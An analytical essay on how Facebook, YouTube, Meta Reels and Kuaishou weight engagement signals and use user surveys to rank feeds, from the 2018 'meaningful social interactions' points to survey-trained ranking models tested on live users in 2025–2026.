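Facebook introduced emoji reactions in 2016 and, from 2017, weighted each one as much as five likes. Its official reasoning was that choosing a reaction takes an extra step and so indicates a stronger impression. But Facebook was also worried that people were posting and talking to each other less, and it often gave new features a high weight to get people to use them. The weight on live video went as high as 600. A weight can therefore be an incentive as well as an estimate of how strongly an action indicates value, which is one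 more reason not to infer a platform's values from its weights.

In January 2018 Facebook reorganised its News Feed around "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said research had found that passive viewing was worse for well-being than contact with other people, and that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports a second motive from internal memos. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether. The two motives are compatible, but they call for different measures of success.

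Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, gives the points for the first half of 2018.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it contained at least five different words or similar units of text. A message or reshare also qualified if it had a photo or video. Facebook then multiplied the points by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. An insult of five different words from a stranger earned 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, the same as nine likes before any discount. Hagey and Horwitz report the same scale except for event replies, which they list at both 5 and 30 points.

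The points were first a metric that Facebook used to count how much interaction it had produced. The feed then favoured posts that it predicted would produce more. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the scoring formula used exactly the same numbers, though Merrill and Oremus describe the reaction weights as part of the ranking itself.

### How Facebook justified the points

An internal note of 21 December 2017 describes how staff arrived at these numbers. They asked how, in little more than a month, they could use "rigorous research and science" to weigh a like against a comment. According to Metz, Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. This is the clearest public case of a platform using survey answers to guide its choice of weights.

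Respondents cared more about who they were interacting with than about the type of interaction, which helped Facebook set the multipliers for closeness. To set the points themselves, staff combined the survey with what they already knew about users and with experiments that gave some posts slightly more likes and others slightly more comments. They used the results to predict how many more posts people would write after getting each kind of feedback. According to the note, the survey "helped validate" and "fine tune" what the data scientists had found, so it seems to have played the smaller part.

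If the aim was to rank posts by their value to readers, the survey's questions were also the wrong ones. Estimating how reliably commenting indicates that value requires answers about particular posts. Saying that a comment from a friend is meaningful doesn't show whether commenting is a sign of a good post. People also comment to argue, and this scale gave an argument between two friends as much weight as a conversation. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society similarly objected to Metz that the note mentions no questions about the posts themselves or about what people wrote in their comments.

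The experiments had the same gap. They measured how much feedback encourages its recipient to post again, which matters to a company short of posts, rather than value to the reader. The survey also seems to have had little influence in at least one case. Many respondents placed little value on reshares of their posts, because they saw a reshare as an exchange between the sharer and the sharer's friends. Yet a reshare with a few words added earned 30 points, the most on the scale.

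A month was a short time for all this. A spokeswoman told Metz that Facebook tested three versions of different strengths on some users before launch.

### What the change did to use and to posts

Facebook got much of what it wanted in the short run. Tests in August 2018 found that the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz write that time spent declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz, citing a research note from November 2019, writes that people spent more time looking at their News Feeds in 2018. Both may be right, because time on the whole platform can fall while time in the feed rises. Still, the difference shows that journalists' accounts depend heavily on which memos they had seen.

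The benefits also varied by country and wore off, so the weights that were best for retention in one country or year were not always best in another. In April 2018 staff found that MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India. By the end of September Facebook had picked 11 countries where it mixed MSI with more recommended video. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased sessions, the number of times people opened Facebook.

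Meanwhile, publishers and politicians had adapted. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the publisher's most divisive posts were the ones that spread. One had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for writing it. A political party in Poland estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Both had an interest in blaming Facebook, and Hagey and Horwitz point out that BuzzFeed's traffic had just dropped by 13%. But in November 2018 a Facebook employee found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and found the same pattern at 13 other popular publishers and sites. The negative comments may not have caused the clicks, since a provocative article may attract both, but the correlation still gave publishers the incentive Peretti described, to post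 divisive material.

### What users said about it

Facebook also surveyed people about the 2018 change, and the results seem to contradict each other. In the summer of 2018, its data scientists repeatedly found that many users thought the quality of their feeds had declined. In a test against a holdout group that year, the share of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction was 0.5% higher with the new ranking, according to Cunningham and colleagues. If that is a relative increase and a third of users normally gave the top answer, about one more person in 600 gave it under the new ranking.

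The holdout group kept the old ranking, but its posts came from the same publishers and political parties as everyone else's. If those sources had already become angrier, both groups received angrier posts, and comparing the groups would not show the difference from before. The new ranking could have been very slightly better for each person who received it while the change as a whole made the feed worse for everyone. The summer surveys could have detected such a decline, but without an unaffected comparison group, they could not have separated it from the effects of anything else that annoyed people about Facebook in 2018.

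Answers to broader questions changed even less. Facebook asked 100,000 people about their general well-being and found no difference between those with the new ranking and those kept off it for six months. If the two groups were equally large, the survey would probably have detected a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations. The result is therefore good evidence that the new ranking did not noticeably change the average well-being of the people who got it within six months. It is much weaker evidence about effects that reached both groups, and no evidence about whether small groups of users were badly affected.

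According to a 2019 document, the change had at most barely significant effects on users' satisfaction with the feed, on its relevance, and on whether it showed people who were important to them. The last result is the most informative, because the stated purpose of the change was to bring friends and family closer. By 2020 Facebook's researchers considered general questions about attitudes to the company "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

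### Asking about bad experiences

Narrower questions worked better. Meta ran a continuing survey on Facebook and Instagram called TRIPS ("tracking reach of integrity problems survey"), which asked whether people had encountered particular problems in the past seven days, including bullying, nudity, misinformation and impersonation. Because the questions were about specific experiences, a change in ranking could shift the answers in an ordinary experiment. Meta also used similar questions to compare its products with competitors'.

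Such surveys find things that classifiers miss. A classifier is a model trained to recognise a certain kind of content, such as harassment. It makes mistakes, and it applies the company's definition, which may differ from the user's. Cunningham and colleagues add that it lacks context. The same remark can be a joke from a close friend but frightening from a former partner, and the text alone doesn't show which.

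In a 2020 experiment, Instagram compared users who had its recent product changes with a holdout group without them. Asked about bullying and its severity, people with the changes reported it as often as the others but described it as less severe. Neither a count of offending posts nor a question asking only whether bullying had occurred would have shown this difference.

Surveys can also miss misinformation, because people report it only if they realise it is false. A drop in reports might therefore mean that there is less misinformation or that it has become more convincing. Classifiers and surveys of bad experiences are most useful together, and a large gap between their results is worth investigating.

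In another Instagram study, hiding like counts reduced by 2% the number of people who reported that they had compared themselves unfavourably with others, but the study found no effect on general well-being. Well-being also depends on sleep, money, health and family, so a 2% improvement in one experience would be nearly impossible to detect in a general measure, even if it was real and worthwhile.

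### The angry reaction

The weight on angry reactions fell in stages, which Merrill and Oremus trace through the files.

| Period | Love, in likes | Angry, in likes |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, first cut | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 2 | 0 |

In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on political and health misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news. That July, staff began proposing lower weights for some reactions. The proposal required executives to accept that different emotions could have different weights, and at the last minute the company decided against applying it worldwide. Some employees defended anger, and one pointed out that posts that make people angry may be essential to protests against corrupt governments.

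Self-report helped to settle the matter. Further research found that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts, whether from friends or strangers. Like the 2017 survey, this research concerned the experience of the person posting, not what readers valued. The final choice also depended on how it would look. A July 2020 document quoted by Metz records that the team had asked the communications department whether zero or 0.5 was "more externally defendable".

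After Facebook cut the weight on the angry reaction to zero, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before. Merrill and Oremus conclude that there was no trade-off between reducing such content and keeping users active. That is probably right for this change, but the same round of adjustments raised the weights on the love and sad reactions and stopped counting single-character comments, so the change to the angry reaction may not account for all of the improvement.

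The magazine Reason (2021) objected to the coverage of the leak, pointing out that love had the same weight as angry and that people used it about 25 times as often. In a typical week there were 63 billion likes, 11 billion loves and 429 million angry reactions. At five points each, angry reactions would have supplied less than 2% of the points from these three. Some of the coverage therefore gave the wrong impression that the formula favoured anger over affection. However, a feed ranks posts against each other, and the average over all posts is a poor guide to how any two compare. A false story about a vaccine may get few loves and many angry reactions, and the weight of five would have raised such a post in the ranking.

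Giving all the reactions the same weight was a mistake because they are evidence of different things, and even one type of reaction can be ambiguous. Zuckerberg once told a user in a public comment to use the angry reaction to show dislike of a post, at a time when that reaction led the system to show more posts like it.

### Predicting what people would say about a post

By 2020 Facebook was also asking users about individual posts and training models to predict their answers. In one test, it used the predicted answer to "Is this post worth your time?" as an additional factor in ranking political posts. Over 15 days, views of misinformation fell by 12%, according to the internal document that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

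Misinformation views are a more independent test of the new term than the same survey would have been, but the result does not show what caused the 12%. If users tend to rate political posts low, the new term may have pushed down political posts of every kind, including misinformation. Fifteen days is also too short to show whether people came back less often or publishers would have adapted, as they did after 2018.

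A second question was whether a post was "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated "bad for the world", especially the top 1 or 2% by reach. Facebook's engineers trained a model to predict that answer and demoted the posts that scored high. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) report in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* that the first version made objectionable posts less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. The team wrote that the results "were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". A second version demoted more posts, but less strongly. It left more of the objectionable posts in the feed, did not reduce sessions or time spent, and won approval.

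In effect, the survey got as much weight as it could without reducing sessions. Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, replied that the company never makes a change to the feed "solely" because of its effect on time spent, and that the employees who had talked to the newspaper had no power to decide. His reply is consistent with the account, since a company can reject a change because of one metric and still consider other things.

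The loss of sessions might have been temporary. In another experiment, Facebook stopped using many of its quality terms, such as those against clickbait, to rank the feeds of a random group. After a month this group saw about 0.4% more posts than other users and was more active by most measures, but after two years it was less active. In *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024), Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for four and a half years, says it is hard to persuade people to accept worse figures now for a benefit they may see in two years. Nobody seems to have run the stronger "bad for the world" model for long enough to find out whether it would also have made users more active in the long run.

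Cunningham and colleagues report that former employees claim Facebook chose the survey wording "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. The claim has thin support, as the paper's only reference for it is an earlier piece by Cunningham himself. But an internal document says that the question was "meant to support demotion models", and several people at the workshop described similar searches for a wording that fitted existing quality scores. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can use an innocuous question to justify a controversial intervention.

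If that is what happened, the answers are still genuine, but they can't independently confirm that users share the company's idea of quality, because the company would have dropped a question on which users disagreed with it. "Good for the world" also asks users to judge a post's effect on society. Someone can enjoy a post, want more like it, and still think the world would be better without it. A platform that ranks such posts lower may be doing the right thing, but it is not simply giving that person what they asked for.

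Facebook used a similar approach for comments, asking people in 20 countries in 2019 whether a comment was of high or low quality. Comments that did well in the survey contained less bullying and were more likely to get a love reaction, and staff reported that the prediction models also worked well in languages other than English. Cameron and colleagues list a file about using a comment survey to evaluate changes to the MSI metric itself. If Facebook had done this in 2017, it could have noticed before launch that some comments worth 30 points were insults.

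### A cheaper signal that agrees with surveys

Facebook trained the dislike model, a ranking term, on taps of the X in a post's corner, so the shortage of survey answers did not limit it. The model increased "worth your time" and "useful political discussion" answers, and raised by 3.9% the number of people who said a post helped them understand political issues. It also made "viral inflammatory content" 8 to 10% less common. Cunningham and colleagues date the analysis to 2022, but they cite it from the Facebook Papers, which Haugen disclosed in 2021, so the test was probably earlier.

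People use negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones, but on Facebook's scale that is still far more data than a survey can provide. Negative reactions are also harder to misread than comments, because people hardly ever remove a post they like from their feed. However, people can coordinate to use them against someone. Facebook found that it could identify low-quality sources by looking for accounts that got negative reactions from many different kinds of people, which makes an organised campaign by one side less effective. Ranking this way improved answers to the question "is this high quality" by more than 2%.

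The dislike model is the strongest case in the files for using surveys as a check, because the answers to several different questions moved in the same direction. Favourable answers rose by only 3 or 4%, which is worth having on a platform with billions of users, but few of them would have noticed.

### Taking the weights off political posts

Facebook could remedy the effects of MSI more directly by no longer counting comments and shares where they did the most damage. Its data scientists traced much of the trouble to "downstream MSI", a term in the ranking formula that raised a post in a user's feed if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on or share it. In spring 2020 Facebook reduced this term for posts about politics and health, after early tests in which false content spread less with the change.

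In April 2020, staff proposed extending the change. Zuckerberg was willing to test the extension but not to launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", according to a memo that Hagey and Horwitz quote. MSI had been the company's goal for two years by then. Zuckerberg had introduced it as a better measure of what people value than time spent, and changes based on other measures of value now had to avoid reducing it.

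In August 2021 Facebook announced it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. The change was part of a wider effort to show less politics, which Hagey and Horwitz say user surveys had prompted. Internally, the company described the change more bluntly, saying "We take away all weight" that a predicted comment or share gave a political post. Two other platforms at the 2024 paper's workshop also said they ranked political and health posts differently from other posts.

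Facebook had concluded that a predicted comment is weaker evidence of value under a political post than under a friend's holiday photo, so it weighted predicted comments differently for the two kinds of post. This is a crude version of measuring value-faithfulness separately for each kind of content.

A platform that removes a bad signal still needs to find a good one. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) attributes a fall in news visibility to a series of such changes, including this one. Iyer told Hendrix that he hoped platforms would use surveys and other signals of quality to reward better political posts, not just show fewer political posts.

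### YouTube from clicks to satisfaction

Much of the public evidence about YouTube's ranking comes from the company's own engineers. It includes fewer embarrassing memos than the evidence about Facebook and no comparable record of rejected proposals, but the main changes to the ranking are clear. In 2012 YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks dropped at first, but retention increased in the long run.

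Watch time helps identify videos with misleading titles, because people leave once they realise what they have clicked on. It doesn't identify videos that people watch to the end and regret, which is the problem in the two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues. To find those, YouTube used surveys that asked users what they thought of a video and which good qualities it had. One version offered the answers "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". Four of the five are favourable because people tend to give high marks to almost everything, and a platform learns little from a scale on which nearly everyone picks the top two answers.

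In a 2019 paper that Cunningham and colleagues cite, YouTube's engineers describe training a deep neural network to predict survey answers and using the predictions in ranking, among other "satisfaction objectives". The company said in 2021 that it had trained a model on the answers it received "to predict potential survey responses for everyone". YouTube had moved from using surveys to learn about its videos to optimizing its rankings partly for predicted survey answers.

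YouTube has also surveyed people about whole visits. In 2023 it asked users which problems they had noticed on their homepage that day, such as too many clickbait videos or too few new topics. These answers are easier to act on than an overall rating because each one identifies something an engineer could change.

An average can still hide the experience of the users whom a recommender serves worst. A 2021 paper describes a change to YouTube's recommender intended to reduce the "unhealthy" content seen by the 5% of users most exposed to it. A small survey of all users would include few of these people, and an improvement for them would barely change the average.

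### What the companies disclose in 2026

Meta's public description of Facebook's Feed gives no numerical weights, but it does show whether some of them are positive or negative. An angry reaction once counted as much as five likes, whereas a predicted angry reaction now lowers a post's ranking. Meta also says that the importance of each prediction varies from person to person. For someone who never uses the like button, time spent reading may be a better sign of value than a predicted like. A table of weights as simple as the one from 2018 could not describe such a system.

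The list also shows that some of the 2018 approach has survived. The predictions that Meta groups as the best indicators of value include how many further comments or replies a post will get if the user comments on it or shares it. This closely resembles downstream MSI. The prediction that the user will find the post worth their time is one group lower. In 2024 Iyer told Hendrix that engagement terms had always dominated ranking at Facebook and still did. Meta's grouping is consistent with that, though it orders the predictions only roughly.

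Lawsuits have revealed more internal figures, mostly about settings. In a 2023 case against Meta, Massachusetts quoted a 2021 company document on hiding like counts, which reported that 0.72% of people turned the feature on themselves, while 35% left it on when it was the default. Lawyers choose such passages to support their case, but the gap between these figures is hard to dismiss, and it is a reason not to treat an unused setting as a preference. Documents from 2022 in the same case report that young people found trying to change their notification settings "overwhelming".

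Outsiders know that Facebook and YouTube use predicted survey answers in ranking, but not how much weight the predictions get, how well they match real answers, or how often they change which post comes first. Among these companies, only X publishes its main weights, and even its code doesn't make clear what the survey in the feed is for.

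## Live experiments with survey-trained ranking at Meta and Kuaishou

Since late 2025, engineers at Meta and at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, have published accounts of ranking systems trained on survey answers and tried on live users. In tests of one or two weeks, people came back very slightly more often, and at Meta they also reported and dismissed fewer videos. But the companies measured success mostly by behaviour, or by the same question they had trained on, so it is much less clear whether users were better off.

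### From a few answers to a score for every video

Meta has described two such systems that follow much the same steps. First, the platform surveys a random sample. On Facebook Reels, its short-video feed, Meta asks "To what extent does this video match your interests?" in a randomly chosen share of viewing sessions. Users answer on a scale from 1 to 5, and Meta collects thousands of answers a day.

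The platform then corrects for who answered. Suppose 2% of heavy users answer the question but only 0.5% of light users do. Without this correction, the model would mostly learn the tastes of heavy users. The platform can use each person's age, region and past activity to estimate their probability of answering, and weight each answer in inverse proportion to it. A light user's answer then counts four times as much as a heavy user's. This corrects only for differences that the platform has on record.

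*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) converts answers on a five-point scale into yes-or-no labels, counting the top two answers as yes and the bottom two as no. It leaves out neutral answers because including them made the predictions worse. Yes-or-no labels hold less detail than a scale but are easier to learn from.

The platform uses these labels to train a survey prediction model. Both of Meta's are small and sit on top of the main ranking model, which already predicts how likely the user is to like, share or skip the video. The small model takes those predictions as inputs, along with some facts about the video and the user, and learns which combinations go with a yes. In *Retentive Relevance* it is a logistic regression:

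probability of yes = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's and b are numbers fitted to the survey answers, and σ is a function that turns any sum into a probability.

Many of the x's are predicted actions, so the sum inside the brackets is much like an ordinary scoring formula with weights fitted to survey answers. Using surveys to choose weights is therefore closer to adding a predicted survey answer to the score than it first seemed. Fitting the weights this way also gives less weight to noisy predictions, as Milli and colleagues recommend, because noisy inputs are less useful for predicting the answer. But the model still can't tell apart two videos with the same inputs.

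The last step is to change the ranking. Bakhshi and colleagues add a fixed boost to videos with a high predicted probability p and subtract from the score of videos with a low one:

- if p is above 0.76, add α
- if p is below 0.38, subtract β × (0.38 − p)
- otherwise, leave the score alone

If α = 0.1 and β = 0.5 (both invented values), three videos with scores of 0.58, 0.55 and 0.50 and predicted probabilities of 0.20, 0.70 and 0.80 would end up with scores of 0.49, 0.55 and 0.60, which reverses their order. A video with a predicted probability of 0.77 would get the whole boost, but one at 0.75 would get none.

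The thresholds show how uncertain the predictions are. Bakhshi and colleagues chose 0.76 because 80% of the answers above it were yes, and 0.38 because 60% of the answers below it were no. Leaving neutral answers aside, users would have said yes to roughly 40% of the videos that the system demotes. The penalty is proportional to the distance below 0.38, which limits the harm from these mistakes because borderline videos lose very little.

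### Meta's True Interest model

In January 2026 Meta announced that Reels now ranks videos partly by users' predicted answers to a survey question about their interests. The predictions come from what Meta calls its User True Interest Survey model. Meta's research had found that people's interests go beyond topics to a video's sound, production style and mood, which its earlier rules for inferring interests from behaviour captured poorly. Meta compared both the model and the earlier rules with real survey answers.

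| Measure | Earlier rules | True Interest model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of videos classified correctly) | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision (share of predicted matches that users called a match) | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall (share of users' matches that the method found) | 45.4% | 66.1% |

Both columns imply that users considered about 39 videos in 100 a match. The earlier rules labeled 37 in 100 as matches, 18 of them correctly. The new model labels 41 as matches, 26 of them correctly. Always guessing "no match" would have been right 61% of the time, slightly more often than the earlier rules, so part of the improvement reflects a poor starting point. Still, the new model's predictions have a correlation of about 0.4 with the answers, compared with the 0.2 that one platform at the 2024 workshop on ranking signals gave as typical.

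Meta then tested the model on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34%. Because Meta trained the model on the same survey, the change in ratings is weak evidence that people are better off. Meta also reports better retention but gives no figure and doesn't say how long the test ran.

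Meta also uses the model's predictions to rebuild users' interest profiles and to train the systems that search for candidate videos, so the model influences which videos reach the final ranking. According to Meta, people now see more niche videos and fewer that are popular with everyone. If so, surveys may help with the problem Besbes and colleagues identified, that a platform that maximises engagement never finds out who loves niche items. Boosting videos in the final ranking could not solve this problem alone, because a boost only applies to videos the system has already found.

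### Asking people whether they will come back

Bakhshi and colleagues, all at Meta, wanted a survey question that predicts retention. The question they wrote asks how likely people are to "return to [platform] to view more posts like this". They base it on a psychological theory that people's intentions predict their actions well. They tried the wording in interviews with eight people, then compared the question with two more familiar ones on a video feed in 18 countries from December 2024 to January 2025. Each question appeared right after a video, whether the user had watched or skipped it.

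To compare the three questions, the researchers tried to predict which users would return the next day. Users counted as returning only if they watched more than a minimal number of recommended videos, so opening the app just to message a friend didn't count. The baseline model used each user's activity over the past 28 days, what they had done that day, how they had responded to the video, and facts about the user and the content. The researchers then added the answer to one of the three questions. The table shows accuracy and AUC, the probability that the model scores a random user who returned higher than a random user who didn't.

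| Added to the baseline | Answers collected | Accuracy, all users | AUC, all users | Accuracy, users with little history | AUC, users with little history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 78.0% | 0.830 | 73.0% | 0.630 |
| Likely to return for more posts like this | 63,708 | 83.0% | 0.860 | 76.0% | 0.700 |
| Worth your time | 76,263 | 78.0% | 0.828 | 73.2% | 0.632 |
| Matches your interests | 58,872 | 78.2% | 0.838 | 73.1% | 0.635 |

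Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference. Among users with little history, an answer of "very likely" raised the predicted chance of returning by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did.

One tap about one video adds surprisingly much to a month of records, and I suspect that much of what the answer reveals is about the person, not the video. Someone who opens the app every morning can truthfully answer "very likely" about almost any video, while someone about to delete it will answer "very unlikely" even about a good one. This would also explain why the answer helps most with users whose habits the platform doesn't yet know. If so, the answer is good for predicting who returns but less useful for ranking, which depends only on which of several videos suits a given person. Adding the same amount to all of one user's scores doesn't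 change the order of their videos. To test this, Meta could ask the same people about several videos and check whether they return more often after seeing the ones they rated above their own average.

A smaller problem with the comparison is that Meta asked each question separately, but the published table has a single baseline for all three. If the respondents to one question were easier to predict than the respondents to the others, part of the gain might come from the sample. The gap of five percentage points is probably too large for a difference in samples to explain fully.

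Answers to the question also seem to reflect something about the content. They had a correlation of 0.63 with "worth your time" and 0.58 with "matches your interests". They were closer to "worth your time" for videos about learning, motivation and do-it-yourself, and closer to "matches your interests" for videos about celebrities, technology and fashion. People's reasons for coming back to a video seem to depend on its topic.

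Bakhshi and colleagues also found that the survey answers shared little information with likes, comments and other behaviour. They count this as an advantage because the survey adds something new, but it also makes ranking harder. The model that predicts survey answers relies largely on predictions of behaviour, so the less the answers are related to behaviour, the less well it can predict them. The test of next-day return used people's real answers, but the live feed has to rely on predicted ones.

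### Fourteen days on the live feed

Bakhshi and colleagues added the boost and the penalty to the final ranking stage and ran a test for 14 days.

| Outcome | Change | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030 | ±0.026 |
| Rate of skipping | −0.188 | ±0.085 |
| Rate of liking | +0.169 | ±0.100 |
| Communication activity | +0.052 | ±0.039 |
| "Not interested" taps | −2.6 | ±1.3 |
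| Negative feedback | −1.527 | ±0.095 |
| Reported content | −1.36 | ±0.11 |
| Ratio of reports to likes | −0.825 | ±0.075 |

The published table's heading gives the changes in percent, but its caption and the text give them in percentage points. Percent is almost certainly right, because sessions per user is a count, which can't change by a percentage point, and people tap "not interested" far too rarely for the rate to fall by 2.6 points.

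The 0.030% increase in sessions is tiny, about one extra session for every 48 users over the two weeks if people open the app five times a day. It is also the least certain result in the table, at 2.3 standard errors from zero, compared with about 24 for reported content. Bakhshi and colleagues list only the statistically significant changes and don't state how many outcomes they examined. If they examined twenty, about one would be expected to pass the usual threshold by chance. The rise in sessions could be such a result, but the drop in reports is too many standard errors from zero to be explained that way.

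*USM* (2024) describes a similar result from another survey-trained model on a different platform. After the model launched, user reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57% and survey answers calling a video inappropriate by 2.06%. Demoting videos that people would criticize seems to reduce complaints fairly reliably.

But it isn't clear that the platform needed a survey to get this improvement. The model in *Retentive Relevance* also takes signs of negative feedback as inputs, and Facebook had earlier reduced inflammatory content with a ranking term trained only on people dismissing posts. Bakhshi and colleagues compared the feed with and without their new term, but they didn't include a third group whose ranking used the same inputs, tuned just as carefully, without survey answers. Without that group, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the survey.

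### Kuaishou's separate pathway for answers

Kuaishou asks a plainer question, "Are you satisfied with this video?", and users can choose satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. The question appears at the bottom of the player while the video runs, and users answer with one tap. In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) explain that they want to capture the quality of the experience as it happens. By design, the answers therefore measure satisfaction in the moment rather than what users would endorse on reflection.

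The questionnaire appears on about 0.5% of video views, and fewer than 2% of users shown it respond, so fewer than one view in 10,000 yields an answer. At that rate, someone who watches 200 videos a day would answer less than once in 50 days. The questionnaire appears only after a user has watched for seven seconds or seen half the video, so respondents have some basis for an opinion, but Kuaishou gets no answers about the videos they liked least and left at once.

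Kuaishou ranks videos with a neural network that takes predicted actions as inputs, rather than with a list of fixed engagement weights like X's. The network trains on pairs of videos where behaviour suggests that the user prefers one, and training raises that video's score relative to the other's. If engineers simply added survey answers to this data, the behavioural examples would overwhelm the survey answers.

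Li and colleagues' system, EASQ, gives the survey answers their own part of the network. The main network multiplies its inputs by a large table of numbers, and EASQ adds to that table the product of two much smaller ones. Engineers call this technique low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. If the large table is 1,000 by 1,000, it holds a million numbers, while two small ones of 1,000 by 8 together hold 16,000. A few answers are enough to adjust the small tables. Further up the network, separate layers turn the result into a predicted satisfaction score.

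The main ranking uses the output of the small tables but can't change them when it learns from behaviour. Likewise, the survey part uses the output of the large table but can't change that table when it learns from survey answers.

EASQ then brings the main ranking into line with the answers, using preference optimisation, a method from the training of language models. Take one video that drew the answer "satisfied" and another that drew "dissatisfied". Write y₊ and y₋ for their scores in the main ranking and s₊ and s₋ for their scores in the survey part. Training reduces the quantity

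loss = −log σ( β [ log(y₊/y₋) − log(s₊/s₋) ] )

with β set to 0.1. The survey part's scores are held fixed in this step, so the loss can only fall if the main ranking gives a higher score to the satisfying video relative to the other. The push is stronger when the survey part separates the two videos more clearly than the main ranking does, but with β at 0.1 the difference is slight. If s₊/s₋ is seven times y₊/y₋, the push is at 55% of its maximum, and if it is a seventh, 45%. The direction always comes from what people answered.

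Users then see videos in the order of the main score alone. The survey answers have already changed the network that produces this score, so it has no separate survey term. An engineer at Meta can look up α and β and calculate how far the survey moved a video. At Kuaishou, the nearest equivalents are settings for how strongly the answers count in training. Li and colleagues found that increasing the weight on the preference loss improved the ranking of survey pairs up to a point and then made it worse.

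### Kuaishou's seven-day tests

Li and colleagues tested EASQ for seven days in two parts of the app, with 5.1% of the main traffic.

| Outcome | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Retention over seven days | +0.042% | +0.043% |
| Time in the app | +0.401% | +0.344% |
| Watch time | +0.563% | +0.456% |
| Videos viewed | +0.634% | +0.840% |
| Forwards | +2.177% | +2.052% |
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
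| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |

At Meta, retention and sessions rose by about the same amount, while time in the app rose eight to ten times as much in relative terms. Li and colleagues take the extra time as a sign of "sustained user value" rather than short-term optimisation. A seven-day test can't show that the value is sustained, and the extra time could mean either that the videos were better or, as Kleinberg and colleagues warn, that they were harder to stop watching. The increases in retention and satisfied answers favour the first explanation, but the results are also consistent with a mix of both.

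Six months later, a follow-up from Kuaishou showed how much a platform can still get out of behaviour. Shao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty as Remedy*, add no new survey data. They start from the fact that behavioural predictions often disagree, for example when a user will probably watch one video for longer but is more likely to give another a like. Their model, UAME, gives each video an average score μ and an uncertainty σ², and the probability that video i belongs above video j is

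Φ( (μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training pays most attention to pairs with high uncertainty, which are mostly those where the predictions conflict. The feed then ranks videos by μ alone.

Shao and colleagues used questionnaires to check whether UAME brought the ranking closer to what people say. The share of rankings that put a satisfying video first rose from 48.5% to 53.1%. On the same measure, EASQ had beaten the best rival method that also used answers by 47.7% to 46.9% in one setting and by 51.1% to 48.1% in the other. Weighting the behavioural evidence better seems to help at least as much as handling the answers better. But Shao and colleagues ran this check with UAME built on top of EASQ, which had itself learned from answers. UAME also improved predictions of behaviour on a purely behavioural system, but they report no comparison with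 questionnaires for that system. Their results therefore don't show that a platform can do without surveys.

They also report a correlation of 0.65 between the model's uncertainty about a pair of videos and the gap between behaviour and the questionnaire. Part of this correlation follows from how the gap is calculated. If the behavioural predictions split evenly over which video is better, their average is halfway between the two, so the gap is half the scale whatever the user answers. If the predictions all agree, the gap is zero when the user agrees with them and the full scale when the user doesn't. So the correlation suggests that when someone's predicted actions all favour one video, their answers usually do too. It may be fairly uncommon for people to engage with a video in every way and then rate it lower, at least when they are asked while still watching.

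In seven-day live tests, UAME raised retention by 0.009% on the behavioural system and 0.015% on EASQ. Likes rose by about 1%. Shao and colleagues take these gains as evidence that the system aligns with users' true satisfaction, though the live results they list include no questionnaire answers. *DrEM* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), another Kuaishou paper, corrects for errors in the behavioural predictions, which can make a worse video look like the preferred one. The same errors carry over to any survey prediction model that takes those predictions as inputs. *DrEM* too reports its live results as gains in business metrics.

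### Choosing a question because it predicts retention

Before a platform trusts a survey question, it needs evidence that the question is valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. Li and colleagues checked theirs against behaviour. People who answered "satisfied" had liked, watched and otherwise engaged with the video more than they usually did, and people who answered "dissatisfied" had done so less, which rules out random tapping. But Kuaishou started asking because behaviour is an unreliable guide to satisfaction, so agreement with behaviour can't show that the answers are a better guide. Testing that requires a third source of evidence to tell which is right when the two disagree.

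Bakhshi and colleagues make nearly the opposite argument. They treat the weak relationship between answers to their question and behaviour as a point in the question's favour, and its ability to predict next-day return as proof that it works. But if a company tries several questions and keeps the one that best predicts return, that question may be a poor measure of whether people are glad they returned.

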